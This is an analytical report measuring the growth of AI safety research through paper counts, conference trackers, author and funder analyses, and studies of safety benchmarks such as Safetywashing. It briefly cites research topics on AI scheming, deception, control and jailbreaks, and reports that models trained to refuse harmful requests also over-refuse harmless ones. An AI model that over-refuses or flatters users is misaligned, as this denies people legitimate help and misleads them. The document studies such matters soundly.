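That is about 2.5 times the average of the previous two years. If the count grew by the same percentage every year, it would have to rise by about 36% a year from 2022, compared with 15% earlier. In early 2025, the lower end of the middle half of the Metaculus forecast was 4,700 papers, and even that requires nearly 900 a year.

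Forecasters already expected most of this before ChatGPT. The early 2022 median of 6,600 papers works out to 1,100 a year, about twice the 2021 figure, as *AI safety and timelines*, another entry in the essay contest, pointed out. Hobbhahn's entry, *The next five years*, found that the forecasts implied much faster growth to 2026 for safety papers than for reinforcement learning papers. He thought they implied no growth in safety papers before 2023, but the closing medians do not support this, since 583 papers in one year is 1.6 a day and 1,464 in two years is 2.0 a day.

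The 2026 forecast now looks more likely to be too low than too high. In a 2026 count of papers at three large machine-learning conferences, safety papers rose about fifteenfold between 2022 and 2025, much faster than 36% a year. But that count uses a different definition of safety, and work on explaining medical or financial models may have grown much more slowly.

The 2031 forecast is also odd because, taken literally, it implies that safety research will slow down. Subtracting one closing median from the other leaves about 1,800 papers a year for the four years after 2026, whereas steady growth of 36% would have produced about 2,200 in 2026 alone. The two medians came from different groups of forecasters, so the difference between them may not match what either group expected. But *AI safety and timelines* found the same pattern in the 2022 figures, doubted that research would really slow,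 and suspected that the search terms explained the pattern. Over ten years researchers may adopt new words that the search misses, and some safety research never reaches arXiv.

Forecasters on the site also expected a moderate rise in funding. BellardiaLemonus gives their median forecasts for Open Philanthropy's spending on AI risk as $78 million in 2025 and $121 million in 2030. Open Philanthropy had spent about $80 million in 2019 and 2020 combined, so the 2025 forecast meant its annual spending would roughly double in about five years.

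### McAleese's growth model

McAleese estimated that there were 400 researchers in 2022, about 300 of them technical, and forecast the number of technical researchers. He had only a current headcount for each organisation, so he assumed that each had grown in a straight line from zero at its founding to its size in 2022. For example, he would count an organisation founded in 2018 with 20 researchers in 2022 as having had 5 in 2019, 10 in 2020 and 15 in 2021. He then fitted an exponential curve to the yearly totals and found growth of about 28% a year since 2000.

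Extended to 2025, the curve gives 484 technical researchers. McAleese later counted about 620 FTE for that year, so the model was about 22% too low. It would be easy to conclude that growth had sped up after ChatGPT, but the starting point can account for the whole error. The curve passed through about 200 researchers in 2022, when his own headcount was 300, probably because the 80 or so people he counted outside any organisation had no founding date to enter. Starting from the headcount and keeping the same growth rate gives

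300 × 1.28³ ≈ 629

which is almost exactly what he later found.

That match may be partly luck. The history leaves out organisations that had closed by 2022, which makes the field's past look smaller and its growth faster than they were. McAleese also corrected his 2022 figures after readers commented, raising his estimates for DeepMind and OpenAI from five researchers each to ten, and he has revised the 2025 count too. Some of the difference between the two years therefore comes from better counting. His written conclusion also gives a slower forecast than the curve, from 300 technical researchers in 2022 to 1,000 by 2030. That is about 16% a year and would mean roughly 470 in 2025, well short of 620.

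McAleese expected growth to continue partly because people would need less imagination to believe in AGI as AI improved. This is a mild form of the surge prediction, but he forecast smooth growth without a jump. He also expected the number of papers and posts to rise in proportion to the number of researchers, since the mix of productive and unproductive people would stay the same. Between 2022 and 2025, however, his count of technical researchers roughly doubled while safety papers at the three conferences rose about fifteenfold. Much of the difference could have come from people he did not count, or from authors who began to call their existing work safety research.

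## How many safety papers are published, by whom and on what

Newcomers to AI safety are easiest to see in published papers. A university group that takes up AI safety for a single project will not show up in McAleese's staff counts, but its paper will appear in a conference's proceedings with the authors' employers listed. Counts of these papers differ on how much safety's share of research has grown. One shows it rising more than eightfold between 2022 and 2026, while another shows it staying at about 2% from one edition to the next. Most of the difference comes from what each count includes and how it averages the years.

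### How the two counts work

The first count comes from a public tracker, released in 2026, that covers three large machine-learning conferences: ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. They turn away between 70% and 80% of the papers that researchers submit. The tracker's makers worked in four steps:

1. They gathered all 55,794 papers that the conferences had accepted since 2019.
2. A language model read each title and abstract and put the paper in one of four classes: AI safety, reliability and explanation, ethics and fairness, or general capabilities. The safety class covers the most advanced models and the danger that they act against their developers' intentions.
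3. The language model gave each safety paper one of 17 subjects and scored how central safety was to it.
4. A program searched the first page and the acknowledgements of each safety paper for names on a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders. The language model then judged whether a name showed where an author worked, whom the authors were thanking, or neither.

ETO's count is much broader. It draws on a database of 260 million scholarly articles, according to Semafor, and uses a classifier to identify safety research among all the AI articles there with an English title or abstract. To train the classifier, staff at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology read a sample of articles and marked each as safety research or not, refining the definition as they went. The team then wrote rough rules based on keywords and clues such as the year of publication,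 and kept those whose safety labels were correct at least 74% of the time. The classifier learned from a larger set of articles labelled by these rules. ETO calls the results estimates. If a rule treated recent articles as more likely to concern safety, it may have slightly inflated the growth that ETO reports.

ETO and the tracker define safety very differently. ETO counts research that aims to make AI systems do their intended job in the real world with few harmful side effects. A study of whether a self-driving car still recognises stop signs in heavy rain would qualify, and so would a method for removing racial bias from credit scores. The tracker would class the first as reliability and the second as fairness, and count neither as safety. ETO leaves out most work on privacy, philosophical arguments about what fairness means, and research agendas. Its classifier is also less likely to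 pick up papers on public policy, and few policy researchers publish at machine-learning conferences, so both counts miss much of the work on AI governance.

### The rise at the conferences

| Year | Safety papers | Safety's share | All papers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 0.3% | 2,701 |
| 2020 | 26 | 0.7% | 3,669 |
| 2021 | 31 | 0.7% | 4,674 |
| 2022 | 48 | 1.0% | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 101 | 1.5% | 6,619 |
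| 2024 | 370 | 4.2% | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 744 | 6.1% | 12,249 |
| 2026 (ICLR and ICML only) | 999 | 8.3% | 11,979 |

The share nearly tripled from 2023 to 2024. That is more than a year after ChatGPT's release, but researchers submit papers months before a conference and do the work earlier still, so many of the 2023 papers must have been under way before ChatGPT came out.

The row for 2026 leaves out NeurIPS, the largest of the three conferences, which meets at the end of the year. Even without it, the other two have already accepted more safety papers in 2026 than all three did in 2025. The omission affects the count much more than the share, because safety's share is similar at all three. If NeurIPS accepts about 5,300 papers, as it did in 2025, and 8.3% of them concern safety, the total for 2026 will be around 1,440.

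A second count, *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026), found almost the same curve. It classified 69,290 papers from 2020 to 2025 at ten conferences: the tracker's three, one more on AI in general, three on language processing and three on the ethics of AI. A first pass found 3,172 papers that might concern safety, and a second removed those where safety was only a side topic, leaving 2,182. Safety papers rose from 0.5% of all papers in 2020 to 1.5% in 2023, 4.0% in 2024 and 6.4% in 2025.

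The two counts are not fully independent. Both used language models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, worked from titles and abstracts, and applied a narrow definition that excludes general reliability. Silva did check the labels against those from Gemma, a model from a different family. The two models agreed on whether a paper belonged to either safety or ethics for 98% of papers, after weighting, but on whether that concern was central or incidental to the paper for only 85%. One author then read 124 papers on which the models disagreed and sided with the original labels on 96 of 131 points.

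Papers near the boundary are often hard to classify, and any one year's share could be off by a noticeable fraction. These errors could produce a thirteenfold rise only if the classifier counted borderline papers as safety work much more often when they were recent. Authors may have changed how they describe their work, though, and a classifier that uses abstracts cannot distinguish new kinds of work from old kinds described in new terms.

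The definition of safety affects the counts more than errors do. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, searched 102,329 papers from twelve conferences for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms, then had a language model discard the false matches. They found 2,874 papers that matched only safety terms, 2,959 that matched only ethics terms and 609 that matched both. By this count, the two fields are about equal in size. In Silva's data for the same years, ethics has 4,226 papers, almost twice as many as safety. The main reason for the difference is that Roytburg and Miller counted robustness and explainability as safety, while Silva did not.

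### The flat share worldwide

ETO has published its worldwide figures in three editions, each covering six years. *The state of global AI safety research* reported about 30,000 articles from 2017 to 2022, with annual output up 315%. The next edition reported about 45,000 articles from 2018 to 2023 and growth of 312%. In both, safety made up about 2% of AI research.

The current edition covers 2019 to 2024. ETO's country figures show 11,829 safety articles with an American author, or 21% of the total, which implies about 56,000 articles overall.

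| Country | Safety articles, 2019–2024 | Growth | Share of all safety articles | Share of the most-cited tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11,829 | 66% | 21% | 30% |
| China | 6,772 | 365% | 12% | 16% |
| Germany | 2,588 | 139% | 5% | 5% |
| United Kingdom | 2,471 | 119% | 4% | 6% |
| India | 2,327 | 1,481% | 4% | 2% |
| Canada | 1,486 | 137% | 3% | 4% |

An article counts once for every country where one of its authors works, so a paper by researchers in Texas and Tokyo adds one to America's count and one to Japan's. ETO's *Documentation* advises particular care with the figures for China, because the count omits articles published only in Chinese. Some articles also give no information about where their authors work.

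American output grew by only 66% in five years, or about 11% a year. Other branches of AI research grew faster worldwide over the same period, by 213% for AI in medicine, 165% for autonomous vehicles and related systems, and 886% for large language models, according to ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac*. On the broad definition, then, the United States, which produces the most safety research, had no surge comparable to the one the tracker found at the conferences.

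The American share of safety articles fell from 40% in the first edition to 30% in the second and 21% in the third, but this does not show that American researchers are losing interest. The number of American articles was roughly 12,000, then 13,500, then 11,800. The third edition drops 2018 and adds 2024, which should have raised the total, because American output grew between 2019 and 2024. Some of the fall must therefore come from changes in the data, and ETO has revised how it records authors' employers. Comparisons between countries within one edition are safer than comparisons between editions.

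### Why one share rose and the other did not

ETO's 2% is an average over six years, and the first two editions share five of those years, so even a large change in 2023 would barely have moved the second figure. The rise in the tracker's data also disappears when the data are averaged in the same way. Safety papers make up 0.7% of all papers from 2019 to 2022 and 0.9% from 2019 to 2023, and both figures round to 1%.

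ETO's own growth figures show that the yearly share was rising. Safety articles multiplied by about 4.15 between 2017 and 2022. Over the same years, ETO's *The state of global AI research* found that AI research as a whole more than doubled. If it grew by a factor of 2.2, for example, safety's share in 2022 was

4.15 / 2.2 ≈ 1.9

times its share in 2017. So safety was gaining ground well before ChatGPT, even on the broad definition, and the repeated 2% concealed it.

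ETO last published a share for an edition ending in 2023, so its shares miss most of the tracker's rise, which came in 2024 and later. The current edition allows a rough estimate. ETO reports nearly 200,000 articles on AI in medicine from 2019 to 2024 and says that they are about 10% of all AI articles in English. That implies about 2 million AI articles, so 56,000 safety articles would be 2.8%. For 2017 to 2022, ETO's total of 1.2 million AI articles gives a share of 2.5%. The worldwide share has probably risen a little, but far less than the share at the conferences.

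The rest of the gap reflects a real difference between the two bodies of research. The broad definition includes subjects that thousands of engineers studied before ChatGPT, such as making image classifiers cope with noisy pictures, so the field started large and could not easily grow eightfold. The tracker found 215 safety papers from 2019 to 2023, and ETO found about 200 times as many in a period one year longer. The denominators also differ. ETO's includes work by hospital researchers who train models to read scans and have little reason to write about the safety of AI in general, whereas the conferences attract many of the people who develop the methods behind new models.

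Changes in where AI research happens may also hold down safety's share of AI articles worldwide. Semafor, citing ETO's data, reported that 5% of American AI articles from 2017 to 2021 concerned safety, compared with 1% of Chinese ones. If China produces a growing share of the world's AI articles, safety's worldwide share can stay flat even while it rises in both countries. Nobody has measured the size of this effect.

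The conference share is the better test of the prediction that AI researchers would take up safety once AI became prominent, since it follows the researchers whom early safety workers hoped to persuade. The worldwide share is more relevant to whether research on making AI dependable has kept up with AI's spread into medicine, transport and finance, and it is much less encouraging.

### Who writes the papers

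In the tracker's fourth step, five of the nine safety papers from 2019 had backing from a listed organisation or funder. In 2026, 150 of the 954 papers whose full text the tracker's makers could retrieve had such backing, or 16%. The number of papers with a listed backer rose 30-fold, from 5 to 150, while the number without one rose 200-fold, from 4 to 804.

Nine papers are a weak baseline, because one paper more or less changes the percentage by eleven points, but the later data show the same pattern. About 600 of the roughly 2,300 papers from all years had a link to a listed organisation or funder. Without 2026, the figure is about 450 of 1,330, or a third, so the proportion of papers with such a link fell by about half between the earlier years combined and 2026.

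The makers treat the 150 as a minimum because their list may leave organisations out and the program checked only the first page and the beginning of the acknowledgements. They estimate that they missed about 10% of affiliations, which would raise 150 to around 167. They also could not retrieve 45 papers from 2026, whose titles had changed before final publication. Even if all 45 had a backer on the list, the proportion would be about a fifth.

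The list includes the big AI companies as well as dedicated safety organisations, and the companies' staff often contribute to papers that other people lead. Researchers from Google DeepMind appear on 107 of the safety papers, from OpenAI on 74 and from Anthropic on 51. MATS, a programme that pairs new safety researchers with experienced mentors, is credited with leading the most papers, at 48, but the tracker's makers credit it even when its name appears only in the acknowledgements. Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, follows with 46, though the makers say they were too generous in assigning papers to it. Counting only bodies set up for AI safety would make the dedicated share even smaller.

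On this evidence, the prediction that newcomers would outnumber the early workers has come true at the conferences. The tracker's figures cannot show whether early research drew the mainstream in, as Ord thought it might, because someone who read the early papers, or spent a summer on a safety programme years ago, can now lead a project with no visible link to any listed organisation. The tracker's makers suggest analysing citations as a next step.

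Most people who write these papers write only one. The 6,442 safety and ethics papers that Roytburg and Miller collected had 20,690 authors, of whom 4,564, or 22%, wrote more than one. Some newcomers have not had time to publish again, but much of the growth seems to come from people who work on the subject for a single project, perhaps as students or as one of many co-authors. In the same data, 9,634 authors had papers that matched only safety terms. That is about fifteen times the number of full-time technical safety researchers in 2025, which McAleese put at about 620 by his own definition.

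Few of the newcomers seem to have crossed over from AI ethics. Among people with at least two papers, Roytburg and Miller found that 83% of collaborations were between two authors from the same camp, and about 5% of papers accounted for more than 85% of the connections between the camps. The camps do overlap, since half of these repeat authors had used both safety and ethics terms. The analysis leaves out everyone with a single paper. In Silva's data, the number of ethics papers also kept growing, from 318 in 2020 to 1,213 in 2025, while their share of papers stayed between 5% and 7%. Safety overtook ethics in 2025 with 1,282 papers, but there is no sign that it grew by taking ethics' place.

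Universities and large companies dominate the worldwide count. From 2019 to 2024, Carnegie Mellon published 646 safety articles, Tsinghua 588, the Chinese Academy of Sciences 494 and Microsoft 326, according to ETO. The German engineering company Robert Bosch published 93, more than Nvidia, which suggests that much of this literature concerns cars and machines.

### What the papers are about

The table gives the tracker's figures for 13 of its 17 subjects alongside Silva's. The tracker covers three conferences up to 2026 and Silva covers ten up to 2025, so the columns should agree only roughly.

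| Subject | What researchers do | Tracker (2,328 papers) | Silva (2,182 papers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Work out from a model's internal workings how it reaches its outputs | 657 | 761 |
| Alignment training | Train models to behave as their developers intend | 457 | 398 |
| Adversarial robustness | Make models withstand inputs that someone has altered to fool them | 298 | 127 |
| Red-teaming | Attack models to find out how to make them misbehave | 286 | 422 |
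| Safeguards | Build filters and refusals that block harmful use | 199 | 124 |
| Scalable oversight | Find ways to supervise AI whose work people cannot easily check | 164 | 113 |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | Test whether models could do serious harm, for example in cyberattacks | 55 | 11 |
| Monitoring | Watch running models for signs of trouble | 53 | 18 |
| Multi-agent safety | Study the risks when AI systems interact | 45 | 19 |
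| Scheming and deception | Study whether models hide their aims from people | 34 | 14 |
| Control | Limit the harm a model can do even if it is trying to cause harm | 9 | 2 |
| Model organisms | Create models with a known flaw in order to study it | 5 | 3 |
| Biological risk | Study whether AI could help someone cause a biological disaster | 3 | 1 |

The two classifiers sometimes put the same kind of work in different categories. The tracker has more than twice as many papers on adversarial robustness, and Silva has many more on red-teaming, but the two categories together total 584 papers in one count and 549 in the other. Counts for the small categories are less certain. The tracker has five times as many papers on dangerous capabilities as Silva, although Silva covers more conferences, and its extra year of papers probably explains only part of the difference.

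Both counts are heavily concentrated. The tracker's four largest subjects account for 73% of its safety papers, while control, model organisms and biological risk together account for 17 papers in eight years, or 0.7%. Adversarial robustness was the largest subject from 2020 to 2022, but interpretability overtook it in 2023, and subjects such as scheming and dangerous-capability evaluations have grown from almost no papers.

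Critics of the academic turn had predicted in 2023 that the newcomers would mostly study the faults of existing chatbots. The tracker allows a rough test if we sort its subjects by which systems they concern:

- Red-teaming, safeguards and adversarial robustness mainly deal with attacks on systems that exist now. They make up 783 papers, or 34%.
- Interpretability and alignment training can serve either present or future systems, depending on the paper. They make up 1,114 papers, or 48%.
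- Scalable oversight, dangerous capabilities, scheming, control, model organisms, biological risk, multi-agent safety and the theory of how artificial agents reason matter most for more capable systems. They make up 342 papers, or 15%.
- The remaining 89 papers cover monitoring, policy, forecasting and the welfare of AI systems.

The critics were right that work on today's systems outnumbers work on more advanced ones, by more than two to one. Whether the mainstream has taken up the problems that early workers cared about depends mostly on what the papers in the 48% study. Interpretability, for example, includes both a paper that traces how a small model does arithmetic and one that looks for signs of deception inside a large model. The tracker's makers wanted to score each paper's relevance to existential risk, but found that language models judged it poorly and that people sometimes disagreed.

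Silva found that almost 94% of the safety papers supported their claims with automated measurements, such as scores on a standard set of test questions, compared with 69% of ethics papers. About 1% of the safety papers studied people, and 0.8% drew on systems in use. About one safety abstract in nine mentioned a harm to people or social groups, and none of the 2,182 named Black communities. Silva argues that the field protects an abstract humanity while ignoring harms that particular groups already suffer. Silva acknowledges that the definition of safety produces some of this result, because the classifier sent most work on social bias to ethics. The definition does less to explain the lack of evidence from people, since papers on deception or misuse could study real users and almost none do.

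Silva was also surprised by how little of the research dealt directly with catastrophe. Papers on control, scheming, dangerous capabilities and biological risk came to 28, or 1.3% of the total. In the tracker, the same four subjects make up 4.3%.

These low figures understate the work on such subjects because both counts cover only papers accepted at conferences. They omit preprints, workshop papers, technical reports and blog posts, where a large part of safety research appears. Publication requirements also favour red-teaming, where a researcher can report how often an attack succeeds, over plans to contain an AI that nobody has yet built. The counts are therefore a good record of how far safety has entered mainstream machine learning, but not of the whole field.

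### What companies and universities publish

For *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) collected 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They define safe AI development as developing systems that are unlikely to cause large-scale accidents or enable large-scale misuse. The collection includes preprints and papers on the companies' websites, which the conference counts miss.

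Of the 80 papers, 31 were about improving human feedback. In the standard method, people compare a model's answers, and training pushes the model towards the answers they prefer. That stops working well once the answers become too hard for people to judge, so the companies were also testing AI systems that evaluate other AI systems, and debates between two AIs with a human judge. Another 19 papers were about the inner workings of models, 10 about robustness, 9 about safety evaluations, three about power-seeking, three about honesty and one about model organisms. None were about control or multi-agent safety.

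Delaney and colleagues explained the pattern by what companies gain from each kind of research, which may improve their reputation, help them comply with regulation or make their products more useful. Human feedback helps with all three, because it makes a chatbot less likely to offend people and more likely to give them what they asked for. They predicted that model organisms, multi-agent safety and "safety by design", which includes mathematical proofs that a system will behave in certain ways, would progress slowly without money from governments, charities or universities.

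The conference papers since then partly support this. Model organisms remain nearly absent, with five papers in the tracker. Multi-agent safety has 45, less than 2% of the total but more than scheming or control. Interpretability and training from feedback are popular with both academics and companies, so academics have not simply filled the gaps that companies left. The advice that funders should look for subjects the mainstream finds uncool therefore still applies to much the same subjects as in 2024.

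Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, compared companies with universities directly. From 9,439 papers on generative AI published between January 2020 and March 2025, they identified 1,178 on safety and reliability, using keywords and then a language model. The papers came from five companies (the same three, plus Meta and Microsoft) and six American universities. They divided credit for each paper among its authors' employers, so if two of four authors worked at OpenAI, OpenAI received credit for half a paper.

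On that basis, safety and reliability made up about 16% of the companies' papers on generative AI and 12% of the universities'. Both shares are higher than the tracker's, partly because the definition includes reliability, bias and privacy, and partly because the total covers only generative AI papers. The universities published more safety papers in total, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received more citations for theirs than any of the six universities did. The data omit citations to OpenAI's most influential paper on training with human feedback, so the companies' lead in citations is probably larger than it looks.

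Strauss and colleagues were mainly concerned about what happens after a product reaches the public. Companies concentrated on training and testing models before release, while research on bias had become almost entirely academic. Only 4% of the companies' papers and 6% of the universities' dealt with areas such as medicine, finance, misinformation or persuasion. The universities had 53 papers on misinformation, compared with 8 from the companies. These figures come from a keyword search, which would miss papers that discuss the same harms in other words, but wording alone seems unlikely to explain such low numbers.

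They blame commercial pressure and a philosophy that gives priority to speculative catastrophes. Commercial pressure fits the data better. If fear of catastrophe were steering the research, we would expect many papers on control, scheming and biological weapons, but neither conference count found many. The philosophy could still be influencing research in ways that a count of topics would miss, because many people study interpretability in the hope of detecting a dangerous AI later.

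Independent researchers would have trouble closing the gap in any case, because companies hold the records of how people use their systems and what goes wrong. Strauss and colleagues want companies to share those records with accredited researchers under legal protection. Companies have also become less open about research in general. Published work on generative AI fell between 2023 and 2024 at several of the institutions studied, most steeply at Google DeepMind, which may be holding papers back to protect its competitive position. Paper counts miss safety research that companies don't publish, so these figures probably understate companies' safety research by a growing margin.

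## Whether existing research was renamed as safety

Safety's share of papers at the three large machine-learning conferences rose from 1.0% in 2022 to 8.3% in 2026. Some of that rise could come from researchers applying the label "safety" to work they would have done anyway. Early workers in the field predicted that newcomers would take up their problem, and relabelling would not fulfil that prediction.

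### Three ways for a count to rise

Imagine a university group that has spent years training language models to follow instructions. It had no safety papers in 2020 and has one in 2025, which could have happened in three ways:

- **Old work, new name.** The group wrote the same kind of paper as before, but the abstract now mentions alignment.
- **Old researcher, new question.** The professor dropped instruction-following and began to study how to catch a model that lies.
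- **New person.** A student with no earlier publications joined the group and wrote about lying models.

The count goes up by one each time, but renaming adds no effort, and the professor's move takes effort away from another subject.

A test for renaming could remove the title, abstract and introduction from a research group's papers and ask a reader to classify them by their experiments alone. If the reader puts the 2020 and 2025 papers in the same class, only the name has changed. Distinguishing a professor who moved into safety from a new student is easier, because it only requires looking up what each published before. The search must cover all their work, since an experienced translation researcher looks like a beginner in a collection of safety papers.

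Nobody seems to have published a study that follows individual authors into safety across 2022. The collection that Roytburg and Miller built comes closest, but it starts in 2020 and contains only safety and ethics papers, so it cannot show what researchers worked on before they entered those fields. *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* (2026) provides a method, but applies it to AI as a whole. It used 7.2 million computer-science papers to model which authors moved into AI, given their career age and standing.

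Such a study would also need a baseline, because newcomers were arriving elsewhere too. *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023) reports that the number of people publishing at the main language-processing venues reached 17,829 in 2022, and that first-time authors had been multiplying since the mid-2010s. A high share of first-time authors in the safety literature would therefore be normal for the period.

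The limited evidence comes mostly from interviews. In *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, the interpretability researcher Naomi Saphra called safety a "super, super hot topic" among computer-science students. She and Sarah Wiegreffe had written in 2024 that demand for advisers was pushing some language-processing academics to embrace mechanistic interpretability. Other academics complained that the young people entering this subject kept reinventing existing methods. If they are right, newcomers too can do old work under a new name, and counting them would overstate how much the research had changed.

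Renaming can also be honest. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that until quite recently most academics dismissed alignment as "very fringe". Some of them may have done relevant work without using the word. If they use it now, the old counts were too low and the recent ones are more accurate, so the rise looks steeper than it was.

A newer problem is that papers have become easier to write. The chairs of a mechanistic interpretability workshop reported in *An analysis of AI-generated content* that submissions to its 2026 edition had more than doubled in seven months, and that a noticeable share resembled low-quality AI-generated text. The conference counts include only accepted papers, which should exclude the worst of these.

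### Safety benchmarks that track general ability

The best-known study of relabelling examined not papers but benchmarks, the standard sets of questions or tasks on which researchers score AI models. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues asked whether the models that score well on safety benchmarks are simply the more capable ones. If so, a company could train a larger model and announce its higher safety scores as progress on safety without having done any safety research. The researchers called this safetywashing.

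They measured it in four steps:

1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, which covered school mathematics, medical questions and common sense, among other things. They rescaled each benchmark so that its scores had a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.
2. They used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of the 12 benchmarks along which the models differed most. It accounted for 70.8% of the variation, and a model's position on it became its capabilities score. The scores ran from −7.56 for a very small model to 4.85 for a large one.
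3. They scored the same models on each safety benchmark, reversing some scales so that a higher number always meant a safer model.
4. They compared the two rankings using Spearman's correlation, which is 100% when the rankings are identical, 0% when they are unrelated and −100% when one is the reverse of the other.

They also repeated the comparison using the computation used to train each model, where they could find or estimate it. For scale, they noted that the mathematics sections of the SAT and the ACT, the two American college admission tests, correlate at 81.5%. The capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5% on average. They counted any correlation under 40% as low.

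| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answers questions about long texts | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| ANLI | Handles sentences written to fool older models | 81.5% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives helpful answers in conversation | 78.7% |
| GPQA | Answers graduate-level science questions | 77.7% |
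| Chatbot Arena | Gives answers that users prefer | 62.1% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups alike in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoids stereotypes | 28.5% |
| Human Jailbreaks | Resists tricks that people write to get harmful answers | −31.4% |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Avoids prejudiced guesses when the facts are missing | −37.3% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Behaves ethically in text adventure games | −49.9% |
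| Sycophancy | Does not just repeat the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biology | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks they examined largely measured general ability. More capable models did worse on some of the others and had more knowledge that could help someone build a weapon, so greater ability does not make AI safer overall.

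A benchmark's subject did not reliably predict whether its scores tracked ability. ETHICS and the sycophancy test both belong to machine ethics, but ETHICS tests what a model knows about morality, which larger models know better, while the sycophancy test measures what a model does. Robustness tests also differed. Scores on fixed sets of difficult images or sentences correlated closely with ability, up to 97.9% for one set of photographs, but scores under attacks that search for a model's weak points did not.

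Sometimes the scoring rule alone decides the outcome. Calibration means that a model is right about as often as its stated confidence implies, and researchers often measure it with the Brier score, where lower is better. With invented numbers, suppose model A is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time, and model B is always 95% confident and right 90% of the time. A is perfectly calibrated and B is overconfident. The Brier score adds the squared calibration error to a term that depends on accuracy:

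A: (0.60 − 0.60)² + 0.60 × 0.40 = 0.24

B: (0.90 − 0.95)² + 0.90 × 0.10 = 0.0925

B wins because it is right more often. Across real language models, the Brier score correlated with accuracy at 95.5%, while a measure of calibration error alone correlated with it at 20.1%.

Ren and colleagues described three ways safetywashing happens: people treat whatever a safety team publishes as safety research, companies report flattering scores when the public or regulators press them, and academics describe capability work as safety to please funders. They did not estimate how common each is.

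Critics fairly reply that experiments on scalable oversight need questions the supervisor cannot answer, and that GPQA was written partly to provide them. Stronger models are expected to do better on hard questions. The experiments are meant to test whether a supervision method helps a weaker judge reach the truth, which a correlation across models cannot show. Ren and colleagues answered that existing evaluations do not separate the effect of supervision from the model's own ability, and that researchers increasingly used "scalable oversight" for methods of improving mathematics scores.

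Researchers can control for a model's ability by testing the same model with and without a safety technique. Ren and colleagues accepted this but thought a norm of doing so was too weak to rely on, because later work on robustness to corrupted images had moved away from measures that controlled for ability. They wanted benchmarks on which greater ability alone cannot raise scores.

The study shows where renaming would be easy, not how much has happened. Half of the benchmarks track ability, but that does not mean half of safety papers are capability work. The study also left out research on models' inner workings, the largest subject in both conference counts, because that research had no established benchmark.

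### What later studies of benchmarks found

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them about safety. Two benchmarks presented as measuring the same safety property often ranked the models quite differently. The researchers could not tell whether one was faulty or whether the two used different but reasonable ideas of the property. They also found that accuracy on BBQ, a test of bias, correlated more strongly with reasoning scores than with other bias scores. Ren and colleagues had already found a correlation of 76.8% for BBQ's unambiguous questions and criticised Google DeepMind for reporting scores on them as a safety result. Two years later, BBQ accuracy was often the only bias score that companies published with a new model.

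A model can also look safer by refusing more requests, including harmless ones. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) compared 134 models on eight safety benchmarks and found that the benchmarks measured three separate abilities. Models that refused more harmful requests on two of the benchmarks also tended to refuse harmless requests that looked suspicious, with correlations between −0.67 and −0.77. A single "safety" score would hide this tradeoff between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones.

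*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) audited four safety benchmarks for AI agents, which take actions with software tools. In one of them, R-Judge, a model reads records of an agent's actions and identifies the unsafe ones. Answering "unsafe" every time would score 0.690 on the benchmark's main measure, higher than five of the 21 models tested. The link between R-Judge results and ability depended on the measure. The correlation with a test of general knowledge was 0.71 for balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to safe and unsafe records, but only 0.16 for the share of safe records that a model recognised as safe.

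Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.85 when they had tested nine models, but it fell to 0.16 when they expanded the sample to 20. The 2024 study used 26 models, so its weaker correlations could easily change with a different set. Its strongest correlations, at 80% or more, are much less likely to disappear.

### Broad and narrow definitions

Judging whether research has been mislabelled as safety requires a definition of safety research. ETO wrote its own because no journal or research repository had a settled one. It wanted a definition that specialists would accept and that staff could apply consistently.

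The definition depends on whether a system does its intended job, but makers often don't state what they intend. ETO assumes that they do not want what a reasonable outsider would condemn, so it would presume that a lender does not intend its credit model to discriminate by race. The research must also bear directly on safety. A paper that argues for utilitarian ethics in general would probably not count, but a paper on making an AI system follow utilitarian values probably would. A method for making AI more accurate would not count, although accuracy helps reliability.

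The definition is broad, but it leaves out some work the narrow camp cares about. It excludes indirect effects, and ETO gives the example of an article on how widespread AI might eventually destabilise some kinds of government. People worried about catastrophe might well count that article as safety research.

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) make the fullest case for a broad definition of AI safety in *AI Safety for Everyone*. They argue that equating AI safety with existential risk excludes researchers who come to the subject by other routes, misleads the public about what the field does, and turns people who doubt existential risk against safety measures in general. They see AI safety as part of a long tradition of making dangerous technologies, such as aircraft and medicines, dependable.

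To support this, they searched two databases of mostly peer-reviewed research for AI papers with words beginning "safe", "robust" or "align". They added papers by following references from 11 influential works, then screened all 2,783 and kept 383. The largest group dealt with noisy data and outliers, and the smallest with undesirable behaviour, which included the few papers on existential risk. The method partly explains this result, because a search for "robust" will find many papers on noise, and the review left out the forums where much of the work on existential risk appears.

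The review does weaken one version of the relabelling charge. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh finished their search in November 2023, so most of what they found must predate any rush to adopt the label after ChatGPT. *AI safety* (Juric, Sandic and Brcic, 2020) had already listed explainability among the field's open technical problems and reported a significant rise in research since 2015. Engineers who call robustness or explainability "safety" today are following an established usage.

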